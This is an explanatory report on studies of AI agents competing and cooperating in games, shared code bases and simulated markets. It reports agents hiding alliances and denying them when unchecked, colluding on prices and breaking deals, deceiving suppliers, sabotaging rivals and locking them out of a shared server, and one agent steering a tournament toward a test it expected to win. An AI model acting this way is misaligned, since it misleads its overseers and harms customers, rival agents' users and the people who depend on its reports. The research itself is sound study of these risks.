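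Ten of the twelve models in the main test accepted both tools at least 98 per cent of the time. The other two, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, always refused. Accepting did not guarantee an alliance, because the partner also had to agree. GPT-4.1 accepted the hints every time, but only 3 per cent of the offers led to an alliance because it chose Claude as its partner in 97 per cent of cases.

The wording of the offer strongly affected whether models accepted it. When the offer described the channel as private but not as unfair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted every time. When it mentioned ethical concerns, the larger models accepted at most 16 per cent of the time. The goal also affected some models. Without an instruction to maximise survival and points, GPT-4.1 accepted the hints 14 per cent of the time, down from 100 per cent, but still always accepted the channel. The eight models with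 publicly available weights behaved the same with or without the instruction.

Zeng and Rudzicz repeated the test with four newer models. The table shows the percentage of offers each accepted when the offer did not mention an observer.

| Model | Channel, described as unfair | Channel, neutral wording | Hints, described as unfair | Hints, neutral wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 100 | 68 | 100 |
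| GPT-5.5 | 10 | 100 | 28 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 56 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

The newer models refused unfair offers more often, but nearly all of them accepted the same tools when the wording was neutral. A model that refuses when someone points out the unfairness may not notice it otherwise. It may also assume that whatever the game offers is allowed. When the offer no longer attributed the channel to the game's designer, GPT-4.1 accepted it only 52 per cent of the time, but most other models' answers hardly changed.

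To find out who lost out because of these alliances, Zeng and Rudzicz had four small, older models keep playing after the offer. In Liar's Bar, a card game about bluffing, players lay cards face down and state what they are, and the next player can challenge the claim. Allies used the channel to reveal their cards and to promise not to challenge each other. They challenged 31 per cent of the time, compared with 98 per cent without a channel, and their average score rose from about 10 to 32 points per game. The gap between them and the other two players widened.

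In the other game, Cleanup, four players collect apples from a shared orchard that stops producing when the river becomes too polluted, so someone has to spend time cleaning it. Players can also freeze a neighbour for five steps. Once two players had formed a secret alliance, the other two almost stopped cleaning and freezing, and their scores barely rose, while the allies kept earning. On a scale where 1 means everyone earned the same, equality fell from 0.94 to 0.67 with the private channel and to 0.79 with the hints. The private-channel result is better evidence of what agents do on their own initiative, because the hints were advice on how to play as allies.

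Some agents also hid their alliances. The researchers asked newer models whether they had accepted a tool after they had done so under neutral wording. The agents almost always admitted it if the questioner could check the record. When the questioner could not check, Claude Sonnet 5 denied it every time and Claude Opus 5 never did. GPT-5.5 denied having accepted the channel in 47 per cent of cases when admitting it carried no penalty, and in 13 per cent when admitting it carried one. Sonnet 5 also denied accepting most of the fair tools, so its denials were not limited to unfair advantages.

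### A shared stock with a single winner

Cleanup has no single winner, and *Cooperate to Compete* and So Long Sucker have no shared resource. There appears to be no published experiment in which AI agents can deplete a shared resource and only one of them can win in the end, though two studies come close.

In *Survival Games* (2025), language-model agents play two humans and a robot who each start with the same amount of food. The food does not grow back, players can give it to each other or take it, and those who starve drop out. But each player has its own supply, so nobody has to decide how much of a common stock to leave for the others. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), agents collect energy from shared sources that renew over time, and an agent dies when it runs out. But several agents can survive, and there is no prize for being the last survivor.

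Alliances could either save or waste a shared stock. Suppose a third agent joins the two engineers' agents on their budget of 100 credits. Two of the three could save credits by sharing their test results, so that neither repeats a test the other has run. They could also agree to spend most of the budget early on tests that help only them, leaving the third agent too little to compete. In Cleanup, agents came closer to shutting out their rivals than to sharing with them, and the players outside the alliance soon earned almost nothing.

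Shutting out a rival is riskier when all the agents share a budget, because an agent that is sure to lose may use it up before the allies can run their final checks. The allies may therefore have to leave the rival enough chance of winning that it has a reason to hold back.

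## What do AI agents do as rivals on the same server or in the same market?

Simulated jobs have fewer explicit rules than board games. An agent that has to rewrite a program or run a vending machine may find rivals in its way, but nobody has told it whether sabotage or price-fixing is allowed.

### Three agents and one program

In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment in which three copies of one Claude model worked on the same Python program. Each had instructions to convert it to a different programming language, so at most one could succeed. None knew at first the others existed. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes per model.

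With every model, the agents soon concluded that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They interfered with each other's work more and more aggressively, protected their own and concealed what they were doing. Anthropic sorted the episodes by how they ended. Some ended by force, when one agent shut the others out of the server. Others ended in passivity, when all but one gave up, or in a truce, when all three agreed on a solution, and the rest ended without a resolution.

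Mythos 5 agents reached a truce in 98 per cent of episodes. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most episodes ended by force or were still unsettled after four hours. The agents communicated by leaving notes in the shared files. In many of the truces, they recognised that the others were following different instructions, apologised, removed their harmful code and asked a human to step in.

The 98 per cent figure covers only how the episodes ended. In some runs with Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview, one agent locked the others out before restoring their access and agreeing to a truce. An agent that has shown it can exclude its rivals has a strong bargaining position, so the terms of these truces may have favoured whichever agent acted first.

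Poor coordination may explain part of the older models' results. In a separate experiment, Anthropic had groups of up to 80 agents build a computer game in shared code, with no conflict between their instructions. In the largest groups, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents proposed 876 and 980 changes, but few made it into the final code. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents got most of their changes in, largely by staying out of each other's files, which three agents that must rewrite the same program can't do.

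### A contest of the agents' own making

In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents ended the conflict with a tournament. They agreed to compare how well their versions of the program performed and give the winner the code base. In the case Anthropic describes, the agent programming in Rust won, and the agents using Go and TypeScript gave up their claims.

A tournament can end such a conflict because the program can't be divided and fighting over it is wasteful. Suppose three equally matched agents expect a 50 per cent chance that continued fighting will leave no working version. Each then has about a 17 per cent chance of success. A fair tournament raises this to 33 per cent. Even a tournament that gives one agent a 60 per cent chance and the others 20 per cent each is better for all three than fighting. Weaker agents have reason to accept a more biased tournament when the fight would be more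 destructive.

The Rust agent made use of this by proposing that everyone agree on an objective criterion that all of them could check. It noted in its reasoning that Rust would probably win, called the idea "self-serving but genuinely principled", and at one point reminded itself not to look as if it was seeking a favourable measure. Programs in Rust tend to run fast, so a performance test suited it, while a test of how easily other programmers could maintain the code might have suited one of its rivals. The choice of test was therefore not neutral, even though every agent could verify the result.

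The losers' reason for keeping to the agreement is less clear. Nothing in it stopped them from resuming the fight, and an agent that cared only about its own instructions would have had good reason to do so. Anthropic calls the tournament a commitment device, but it worked only because the agents treated the result as binding. They were copies of one model, which may have made it easier for each to expect the others to accept the result. Agents built on different models might not have that advantage.

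The losing agents' users did not get the language they had asked for, because the agents let a performance test decide, and the users had not chosen that test. A user may have wanted Go because the company's programmers know it, which a performance test does not take into account. Since the program could have only one language, any solution would have disappointed at least two users. But when agents stop and ask a human, people can still weigh the reasons for each choice. Anthropic counts an episode as a truce whether the agents stand down or agree on some other mechanism, so the 98 per cent does not measure how well the agents served their users. The truces did benefit anyone who needed the program to keep running.

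### Vending machines on the same street

Agents in Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation by the testing company Andon Labs, know from the start that they have competitors, whereas those in the code-base experiment discovered the contest as they worked. Usually four agents each run a vending-machine business at the same location for a simulated year. They share a pool of customers, and each is scored on its own profit. An agent that comes second keeps what it has earned, so the contest is not winner-take-all.

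In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026), Li, Acquisti and colleagues gave each agent 500 dollars and instructed it to run a profitable business. They neither encouraged nor forbade deception or collusion. Each agent set its own prices and could see its rivals' prices and stock. The agents could also send one another money, goods and private emails.

Li and colleagues analysed 2,583 emails that 13 models sent in 20 simulated years. A language model sorted the emails, and a program checked their factual claims against the simulation's records. The researchers classified 12.6 per cent of the emails as misaligned, meaning they contained a false claim, manipulation, a threat or a proposal to collude. Every simulation had at least one such email. When language models from two other developers did the sorting, the rates were 11.5 and 10.4 per cent.

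| Type of email | Share of misaligned emails | Share of all emails |
|---|---|---|
| False factual claim | About 65% | About 8% |
| Proposal to collude, explicit or implied | About 21% | About 3% |
| Manipulation or threat | About 14% | About 2% |

Many of the false claims may have been mistakes, though they could still mislead a rival that acted on them. Li and colleagues had a language model examine summaries of the agents' reasoning, and it confirmed an intention to mislead in none of the 131 false-claim emails that had a summary. The summaries are incomplete, however, and in 69 emails that had passed as harmless, they showed an agent knowingly misrepresenting something. Most of the false claims concerned past payments or deliveries of goods. Agents could check payments in their bank records, and they had looked at those records within the previous simulated day in 73 per cent of the cases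 where they made a false claim about a payment.

The proposals to collude were more clearly deliberate. In one email, an agent invited a rival to charge $2.50 for standard snacks and drinks and $3 for water, and offered to share its supplier contacts. Such cooperation benefits sellers at the expense of their customers. Li and colleagues did not count all cooperation as misaligned. For example, rivals pooled their orders to reach a supplier's minimum, which need not harm customers.

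Agents also responded to how others treated them. If at least one of the last five emails from a rival had been misaligned, the odds that an agent's next email to that rival was misaligned were 1.65 times as high. That would raise a rate of 12 per cent to about 18 per cent. Low stock raised the odds by a factor of 1.58, but this link was weaker and no longer statistically clear when the other two language models sorted the emails. Li and colleagues can't tell whether agents that were short of goods misled others to get more or checked their facts less carefully.

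Backward induction predicts that rivals treat each other worse as a known end approaches. In this simulation, the odds of a misaligned email instead fell by about 10 per cent per simulated month, or roughly three-quarters over the year. Agents may have tested their rivals early on and then settled into a routine. Bankruptcy may also have removed some of the worst offenders, but individual agents also became less likely to send such emails. The result doesn't cleanly test the prediction, because misaligned emails include both hostile acts towards rivals and proposals to cooperate with them against customers. Fewer emails about fixing prices could mean that the agents had begun to compete harder.

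Competition reduced profits despite the collusion. Across 12 models, agents earned an average of $1,447 in the Arena and $3,076 when they ran the business without rivals.

### How a price agreement fails

In a round from summer 2026, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 competed in six simulations. The agents knew that their rivals were AI systems but not which ones. According to Inc. Russia, a business news site, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15 a bottle for drinks that cost the sellers $1.50. As soon as the others had agreed, it lowered its price to $2.14. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight, and the next day it matched the lower price. GPT-5.6 Sol then asked the simulation's managers to punish Opus 5 for breaking the agreement. The managers accepted complaints but never acted on them.

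The cut reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's profit on each bottle from 65 to 64 cents and won it a day of its rival's water sales. Opus 5 then matched the cut, which left both charging one cent less than before. Matching does little to deter a seller that can take a rival's customers by giving up one cent a bottle. To deter it, the rival would have to charge much less for a while and accept a loss of its own.

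Opus 5 proposed or joined price agreements in all six simulations and broke 11 agreements, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Opus 5 had the highest average final balance in the test, $11,182, but that figure comes from runs in which each model worked alone, so it does not show that breaking agreements was profitable.

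Collusion also varies a great deal between rounds. According to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Fable 5 was the only one of three models to start price collusion in its Arena round. In the company's other business simulations, it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. Fable 5 sent about six times as many emails to other agents, but the share of those emails about coordination was also more than twice as high.

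Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found no collusion in four later games between these three models, though all of them deceived their suppliers. Differences in training may explain some of the variation between rounds, but each round also had different rivals, and an agent can collude only if a rival agrees to.

### Are high prices the result of collusion?

Simpler pricing experiments leave out the suppliers, stock and deliveries, which makes it easier to see why prices rise. Anthropic placed three to eight agents in a market where all paid the same wholesale price and each tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they started colluding almost at once. In the first round, one warned that a price war "just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic removed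 all direct communication, the agents matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public listings board.

Anthropic treats this silent matching as collusion too. But sellers of identical goods also charge the same price when they compete fiercely, though that price is close to cost. Telling the two cases apart requires knowing how high the price is and what would happen if a seller cut it. Similar agents also do not always cooperate. When Anthropic had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which they could talk, they all chose the same strategy and defected at the same time.

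Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, studied two AI sellers that could not exchange messages. Each agent saw both prices after every round and was told to maximise long-term profit. Prices quickly rose above the competitive level, at the customers' expense, and the researchers later found the same with GPT-5.2. They also reset some markets to an earlier point and replaced an agent's written reasoning with a passage about avoiding price wars. The agent then charged substantially more, which suggests that concern about price wars helps keep prices high.

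An agent can anticipate a price war that its rival would never start. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) tested whether rivals punish a price cut. They copied a running market, forced one seller in the copy to cut its price for one round, and compared the rival's next price in the copy with its price in the original market. For example, if both sellers charge 1.81, the researchers lower one seller's price to 1.63. If the rival then also charges 1.63, it has matched the whole cut.

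Some response is normal even without collusion. After such a price cut by a rival, a seller that cares only about its current profit would lower its own price by about 30 to 45 per cent as much, because its most profitable price is now lower. Tran and Yu therefore look for a stronger response that also makes the original cut unprofitable.

Most of the language models the researchers tested did not punish rivals for cutting prices. Six openly available models charged prices that ranged from slightly above the competitive level to well above what a monopolist would charge. The researchers then multiplied all amounts by ten, as if the market used another currency. This should make no difference to a seller that understands its market, but it changed the relative price level in six of seven cases. Those agents seem to have chosen prices partly by how the numbers looked. Customers pay too much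 in either case, but breaking up cartels would not help if the agents are not colluding.

GPT-5.2 was the exception. It fully matched a 10 per cent price cut, but it reached cartel-like prices in only 2 of 8 sessions, and its average profit was not clearly above the competitive level. Tran and Yu used the same basic set-up as Fish and colleagues, but with shorter sessions, and prices in two of the eight sessions were still falling at the end. Both studies found that GPT-5.2 can keep prices high without exchanging messages, but their results differ on how reliably it does so.

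What agents write is a poor guide to whether they will punish a rival. GPT-5.2 mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46 per cent of its responses. The openly available models mentioned them in up to 16 per cent but did not retaliate. Tran and Yu let agents running one of these models send messages in a trading game. The agents mostly proposed acting together, but none threatened the others or responded when one stopped cooperating.

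Tran and Yu also trained a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, rewarding it for profit. When it trained against copies of itself, it learned to charge a fixed markup regardless of the rival's price. Other versions trained against a seller that copied the model's last price, or against one that often undercut the model. Tran and Yu then paired each version with a copy of itself. The table shows the main run of each, with the gain from a price cut as a share of one round's competitive profit.

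| Rival during training | Profit, compared with competitive profit | Response to a 10% price cut | Gain from the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| One that copies the last price | 1.50 times | None | +39% |
| One that often undercuts | 1.49 times | Matches it in full | −18% |

These two markets look alike in prices and profits, but their sellers respond differently to price cuts. In the first, each seller keeps its price high because the rival it trained against punished cuts. Neither seller would punish a cut itself, so a new competitor could undercut them without any response. In the second, the sellers enforce the high price only weakly. Cuts of up to 5 per cent were still profitable, much like the one-cent cut in the Arena, and only four of nine training runs produced sellers that enforced the price at all.

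Sellers can also set their prices too low. *Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) simulated a market in which five firms sold one product for 365 days. The firms could see some of their rivals' prices but could not talk to each other. Over three runs, 87 per cent of the firms managed by Gemini 3 Flash went bankrupt, as did 67 per cent of those managed by GPT 5.4, mostly because they undercut each other until they sold below cost. None of the firms managed by Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed, and their prices settled at about twice the cost. Customers of the Gemini firms gained little in the long run, because the surviving firm raised its price to more than three times the cost.

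The market's rules help explain why these sellers drove each other bankrupt while others kept prices high. In Tran and Yu's market, a seller that charges slightly more than its rival loses only some of its customers. In Agent Bazaar, each customer compares a few firms and buys from the cheapest, so even a tiny price difference decides the sale. When customers could compare all five firms, more than 65 per cent of firms went bankrupt with every model, even if all five were told to keep prices above cost. This matches the earlier theoretical result that restraint is harder to sustain when a small lead wins the whole prize. The rules can't be the whole explanation, though, because Sonnet 4.6 avoided the collapse in the same market where the other two models did not.

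### Sharing energy to stay active

In markets, sellers can cooperate in ways that harm customers. *The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and Torrielli, 2026) describes a simulation with no customers or other outsiders, so cooperation can help or harm only the agents themselves. Five small, openly available models each start with a supply of energy. They use energy whenever they generate text, with larger models using more, and earn it by answering exam questions. Agents that correctly answer the same question split the reward. An agent that runs out of energy stops working until another donates some.

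Before each of the 30 rounds, the agents recommend actions to one another. They can also see one another's energy levels and recent choices, so each agent has a limited reputation within a run. There is no final contest. Hansen and colleagues told the agents to maximise either their own energy or the group's total, and ran each version five times.

| Result | Own energy | Group's energy |
|---|---|---|
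| Rounds active, three smaller models | 30, 30 and 30 | 23.8, 30 and 28.8 |
| Rounds active, two larger models | 14.0 and 5.2 | 19.2 and 10.4 |
| Donations | None | Up to 29% of an agent's actions |
| Times that agents chose the same question, per run | 12.8 | 8.6 |

Agents with the group goal were better at avoiding each other's questions, and they donated energy almost entirely to the two larger models. The donations achieved little, because the larger models together gained about 10 active rounds per run while the smaller ones lost more than 7. The larger models earned back less than half of the energy they spent, so keeping them running reduced the total that the agents were supposed to maximise.

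These agents were willing to help but misjudged when help was worthwhile. When Hansen and colleagues stopped deducting extra energy for larger models, no agent ran out of energy and none donated, whichever goal it had. Not donating made sense even for agents with the group goal, because moving energy from one active agent to another does not increase the total. Without the discussions, agents chose the same question about 21 times per run under either goal. The recommendations had helped them divide the work, even when each agent's goal covered only its own energy.

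Agents with the individual goal sometimes used the recommendations against each other. They were more likely to advise several others to take the same question while choosing a different one themselves, which wastes the others' effort and leaves more questions free. Open sabotage was rare. In one version, an agent could spend 10 units of energy to make a question worthless for everyone. Only one agent did so, four times in five runs.

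The agents on Anthropic's server had a stronger reason for sabotage than those in The Energy Society, because none of them could finish its task while the others kept changing the program. In The Energy Society, an agent uses 10 units of energy to spoil a question and gains nothing directly from a rival's loss. If the agent with the most energy at the end were the only winner, each unit a rival lost would improve an agent's own chances, and spoiling a question might be worth the 10 units.

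## Which properties of the agents tip the balance?

Different language models can behave in opposite ways in the same game. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) had 25 models play 38 games, ten of which tested cooperation. In those ten, the share of cooperative choices ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6.

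Differences in the models' opponents account for part of this gap. Nine of the most capable models, including Opus 4.6, played only against simple programs with fixed strategies, while the other 16 also played against one another. A model that answers defection with defection will look less cooperative against opponents that defect more often. But the gap remains in rounds after the opponent cooperated, when Opus 4.6 cooperated 93 per cent of the time and GPT-5 Nano 2 per cent. Affonso found that who developed a model predicted its cooperation better than its size, generation or reasoning ability did.

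### Reasoning and ability

Results from 2025 suggested that better reasoning made models more selfish. Researchers had groups of agents play a public goods game in which each agent could put up to 20 tokens into a pot, which grew by 60 per cent before the group divided it. Llama-3.3-70B, which does not reason at length before answering, contributed 18.7 tokens on average. The o1 and o3 models, which do, contributed about 8 tokens, and o1-mini contributed the least, at about 5.4.

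Before each round, the agents also chose between a group without penalties and one whose members could pay to punish or reward each other. Llama chose the group with penalties up to 99 per cent of the time and o1-mini 28 per cent. o1-mini may have contributed even less because it mostly played where nobody could punish it.

These models differ in much more than reasoning, so comparing the same model with and without it is a cleaner test. Affonso did this for two models. The two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.3 and 39.8 per cent of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5 per cent of the time without extended reasoning and 26.5 per cent with it. The low contributions in the 2025 experiment were therefore probably due more to how developers had trained those models than to reasoning itself. Changes between generations are also evidence against a simple link between ability and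 cooperation. Cooperation fell from 50.3 per cent for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano, but rose from 8.3 per cent for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash.

Newer models seem better at recognising when there is no dilemma. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested models on a game in which cooperating gives a player the highest payoff whatever the other player does. Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 cooperated almost every time, while older models were less consistent.

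Yet agents can withhold help even when they lose nothing by helping. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) gave ten copies of a model different pieces of information. Each agent always had two tasks, and each task required four pieces, most of which other agents held. Agents could ask for pieces and send them for free, and the sender kept its own copy. Their instructions were to maximise the whole group's revenue over 20 rounds. A simple program that always asked, shared and submitted finished work completed about 204 tasks.

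To find out why models fell short of this, the researchers ran two more versions. In one, the system sent all the necessary requests, so agents mainly had to answer them. In the other, the system answered every request, so agents only had to ask and submit their work. The table shows each model's completed tasks as a percentage of the simple program's total.

| Model | Ordinary game | Automatic requests | Automatic answers |
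|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46 | 71 | 76 |
| GPT-5-mini | 39 | 19 | 95 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31 | 86 | 26 |
| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6 | 30 | 14 |

Yadav and colleagues found no correlation between models' results in the ordinary game and their scores in a general ranking, although eight models are too few to rule one out. They emphasise that o3 did much worse than the weaker o3-mini. They conclude that o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini failed because they withheld information, since all three did well once the system answered for them.

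The evidence on o3-mini is weaker than this suggests. Automatic requests should have made the game easier, but o3-mini's result fell from 50 to 17 per cent. In the ordinary game, its agents had answered 95 per cent of requests. The automatic requests, perhaps because of their number, may have made it respond less. The evidence against GPT-5-mini is stronger because it answered only 45 per cent of requests even in the ordinary game.

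Sharing information here doesn't affect what an agent earns, so an agent that wants to maximise its own revenue has no reason to withhold it, but one that wants to finish ahead of the others does. The agents could see how many tasks the others had completed, which may have encouraged them to compare themselves with each other even though the instructions mentioned only the group.

More recent results are more encouraging. Mythos 5 agents nearly always reached a truce on the shared server. They were also better at combining what they knew in another experiment, in which Anthropic had groups of four agents choose between two options. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, but each agent also had private information that pointed to the right one. Mythos 5 groups chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, compared with 17 to 36 per cent for groups of other Claude models. A single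 agent with all the facts was right almost every time.

Anthropic treats cooperation as separate from general ability, because its strongest models were also quicker to lock rivals out. Ability probably helps most when agents fail to cooperate because they have misunderstood each other or the game. When an agent would gain by defecting, greater ability may just make it better at noticing that.

### When the game is about to end

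The last round shows whether a model cooperates only to avoid retaliation. Backward induction predicts defection in every round of a game with a known end, but people still cooperate 10 to 20 per cent of the time in the last round. Affonso told the models in advance that there would be ten rounds, and the most capable ones differed sharply:

| Model | Cooperation in round 1 | Cooperation in round 10 |
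|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99 to 100% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | Below 3% | Below 3% |

Gemini 3 Pro still cooperated more than half the time in round nine. This behaviour is the most profitable response to some of the programs it faced, though it does not match full backward induction. A program that plays tit-for-tat cooperates first, then copies its opponent's last move. In the standard version of the game, each player earns 3 points per round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a player who defects alone earns 5. Against tit-for-tat, defecting only in round ten earns 32 points in total, cooperating throughout earns 30, and defecting from the start earns 14.

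Opus 4.6 gave up those last two points more often than not. Affonso suggests that the model may value cooperation for its own sake, or may not apply backward induction to such choices. Its decline to 57 per cent may have little to do with the end of the game, because some of its opponents defected often and it almost always defected after they did. Each of these capable models played only one game per opponent and type of game, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

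Two other studies suggest that end-of-game defection is mainly a feature of newer or larger models. In 20-round games against scripted partners, de Melo and colleagues found that GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash played the last round much like the earlier ones. Newer models in the study ranged from continued cooperation to systematic defection. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) tested models with up to 32 billion parameters. The largest contributed about 2 to 3 more tokens when the end was uncertain than when it was fixed, but it did not work back from the end of the game, and none of the models defected specifically in the last round.

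If agents don't know when a game will end, they cannot use backward induction. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) hid the length of a 15-round game from the agents, and cooperation stayed between 89 and 95 per cent to the end. The paper had compared this result with the prediction for a game with a known end, but withdrew the comparison because the agents did not know the game's length.

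In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) instead told agents the chance that each round would be the last. The agents played prisoner's dilemmas against one another and against programs such as tit-for-tat. With the payoffs given above, a grim trigger can sustain cooperation if the chance of another round, δ, is at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

| Chance that a round is the last | δ | Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated | GPT-4o mini cooperated |
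|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 0.75 | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 0.25 | 2% | 96% |

Gemini's behaviour fits the threshold closely. GPT-4o mini cooperated more when games were likely to end sooner, but this may reflect the length of the games rather than greater trust. It opened by cooperating whatever the odds, and when a game had a 75 per cent chance of ending after each round, it lasted 1.3 rounds on average, so most choices were opening moves, made before an opponent could have defected. GPT-4o mini earned almost as many points per move as Gemini, 2.17 against 2.21. But the researchers replaced weaker strategies with copies of stronger ones between phases, and GPT-4o mini soon disappeared from the tournament.

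The models' written reasons suggest that the odds did influence Gemini. In one of the rare cases where it cooperated despite a 75 per cent chance of the game ending after each round, it had wrongly calculated that the game would last four rounds on average.

The experiment covered in 404 Media's *Gemini Is 'Strict and Punitive' While ChatGPT Is 'Catastrophically' Cooperative, Researchers Say* shows how these older models respond to a short expected future, not to an approaching deadline. No agent knew which round would be the last, and the chance of the game ending stayed the same throughout each game. The article nevertheless describes Gemini as defecting strategically as the final round approached.

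A deadline may matter more in a contest with a single winner. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), pairs of models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Against other models, GPT-5.2 lost all four games without a deadline and won six of eight with one. It was restrained without a deadline but escalated sharply when it would otherwise have lost at the deadline. Claude Sonnet 4 showed the opposite pattern, winning all six games without a deadline and only two of six with one. The games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadline may not explain the whole change. Still, a model's restraint without a deadline may be poor evidence of how it will behave when its last chance to win is near.

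### After a betrayal

Payne and Alloui-Cros also measured how often a model cooperated in the round after its opponent had exploited it. In a tournament with a 10 per cent chance of ending per round, Claude 3 Haiku cooperated again 63 per cent of the time, GPT-4o mini 47 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Flash 9 per cent.

These differences between companies have not lasted. In Affonso's games, Opus 4.6 cooperated only 4.5 per cent of the time after an opponent's defection, and Gemini 3 Pro 2.8 per cent. A gap of less than two percentage points is weak support for Affonso's decision to label the Gemini 3 models "grudge-holders" and put them in a separate category. The measure also covers only the next round, so it cannot distinguish tit-for-tat from a grim trigger. Both strategies defect straight after a betrayal, and they differ only once the opponent starts cooperating again.

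### What the instructions spell out

Instructions can make the same model compete or cooperate. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, agents based on Gemini Pro bid for shares of a resource. Each agent's share was its bid divided by the total of all bids, and it had to pay its bid whatever share it got. The agents faced a social dilemma, because they would all earn more if they all bid low, but each could then gain by bidding higher. In the two-player version, the whole resource was worth 2 to each agent. If both bid 0.5, each would get half and earn 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If both bid 0.1, each would still get half but earn 0.9. An agent whose rival bid 0.1 could earn about 1.21 by bidding 0.35, which would leave the rival with about 0.34.

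The researchers varied what they told the agents:

- Agents told to maximise their profit in the current round ended up at the competitive bids, which are 0.5 each in this example.
- Agents told to maximise their total profit over many rounds changed their actions slowly, and the outcome depended on their first moves.
- Agents that did not know how many rounds there were behaved erratically.
- Agents also told that lower bids would benefit everyone moved close to the best joint result.

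In the last case, the researchers also recommended a strategy of bidding low as a signal, matching low bids and punishing high ones. The result shows that agents can carry out a cooperative plan written for them, but it is weaker evidence for the study's broader conclusion that agents tend to cooperate when they know that a game has many rounds and that all can gain. Both agents still get half of the resource, so whoever collects the bids loses exactly what the agents save, which makes this collusion from the collector's side.

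The second game was a Cournot game, in which each agent chooses a quantity and a larger total makes every unit less profitable. In one run, two agents began at the competitive quantity of 5 each, earning 25 each. One then cut its quantity to 4, the other followed, and by round five both had reached 3.75, earning about 28 each. When the researchers made one agent raise its quantity, the other retaliated, but it returned to 3.75 once the first cut back. This cooperation also faded at the end. One agent raised its quantity to 4.5 in round nine, and in the final round an agent chose 5.25, the most profitable response to 4.5.

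Cooperation also depends on what agents can see. In larger groups, agents learned to cooperate if they saw each agent's choices but acted erratically if they saw only the total. They could calculate their own profits from the total, but they couldn't tell who was cooperating. The engineers' agents could have the same difficulty if they see only how many credits remain.

Instructions about character also affect how quickly agents in a group settle on the same choices. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), groups of three agents with selfish instructions soon did so, but in groups with cooperative instructions, some agents kept contributing while others defected. Specific instructions may help more when agents struggle with the task itself. Yadav and colleagues roughly doubled the output of such models by spelling out when to ask, share and submit.

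### Copies of the same model

Similar agents often make the same choice without agreeing on it. When Anthropic had 30 agents start building a game together, 18 gave their separate versions of the code the same name. In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs gave their first story the same title. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma mentioned earlier, simultaneous defection lowered the agents' overall rewards. Anthropic gives no figures for that game, so it is unclear how often this happened or whether the agents expected it.

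Similarity between agents makes extreme outcomes more likely, with either everyone holding back or everyone grabbing resources, but it doesn't by itself favour defection. If two copies always make the same choice, each scores 3 points per round when they cooperate and 1 when they defect, so they would do best to cooperate. But a copy may treat the other's choice as fixed and conclude that defecting scores more. The other copy is then likely to reach the same conclusion.

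Simultaneous grabbing is especially dangerous with a shared budget because the budget may be gone before anyone can respond. A mixture of models might spend it more gradually, giving the more patient agents time to object. Mixed groups can also cooperate well. In the tournament with models from three companies, Payne and Alloui-Cros recorded cooperation rates of 93 to 96 per cent for all three, although these models also played against two simpler programs.

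### What training rewards

Models with similar abilities can act differently because their developers reward different behaviour. Anderson, of the Cooperative AI Foundation, distinguishes three ways to train agents in groups and expects each to cause different problems.

In fully cooperative training, agents learn to work under a coordinating agent and contribute to a joint result. This may teach them to put the group's task before their own, even when the group is doing something nobody authorised. OpenAI believes this kind of training played an important part in a 2026 incident in which agents deferred to a group of other agents.

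Developers may in the future train agents on relative performance, rewarding each agent for its apparent contribution to a joint task. This would give agents a reason to claim credit for others' work and to hide their own work from teammates who might claim it. An agent could then gain from a teammate's failure even though both work on the same task.

Competitive training rewards agents for doing well against rivals, for example in a simulated market. There is some evidence of its effects. According to Anderson, Claude lied, formed cartels, threatened rivals and refused refunds in Vending-Bench Arena. Anthropic attributed this to training on business tasks and training to resist hostile agents. The behaviour disappeared in Opus 4.8, which the company developed without this training.

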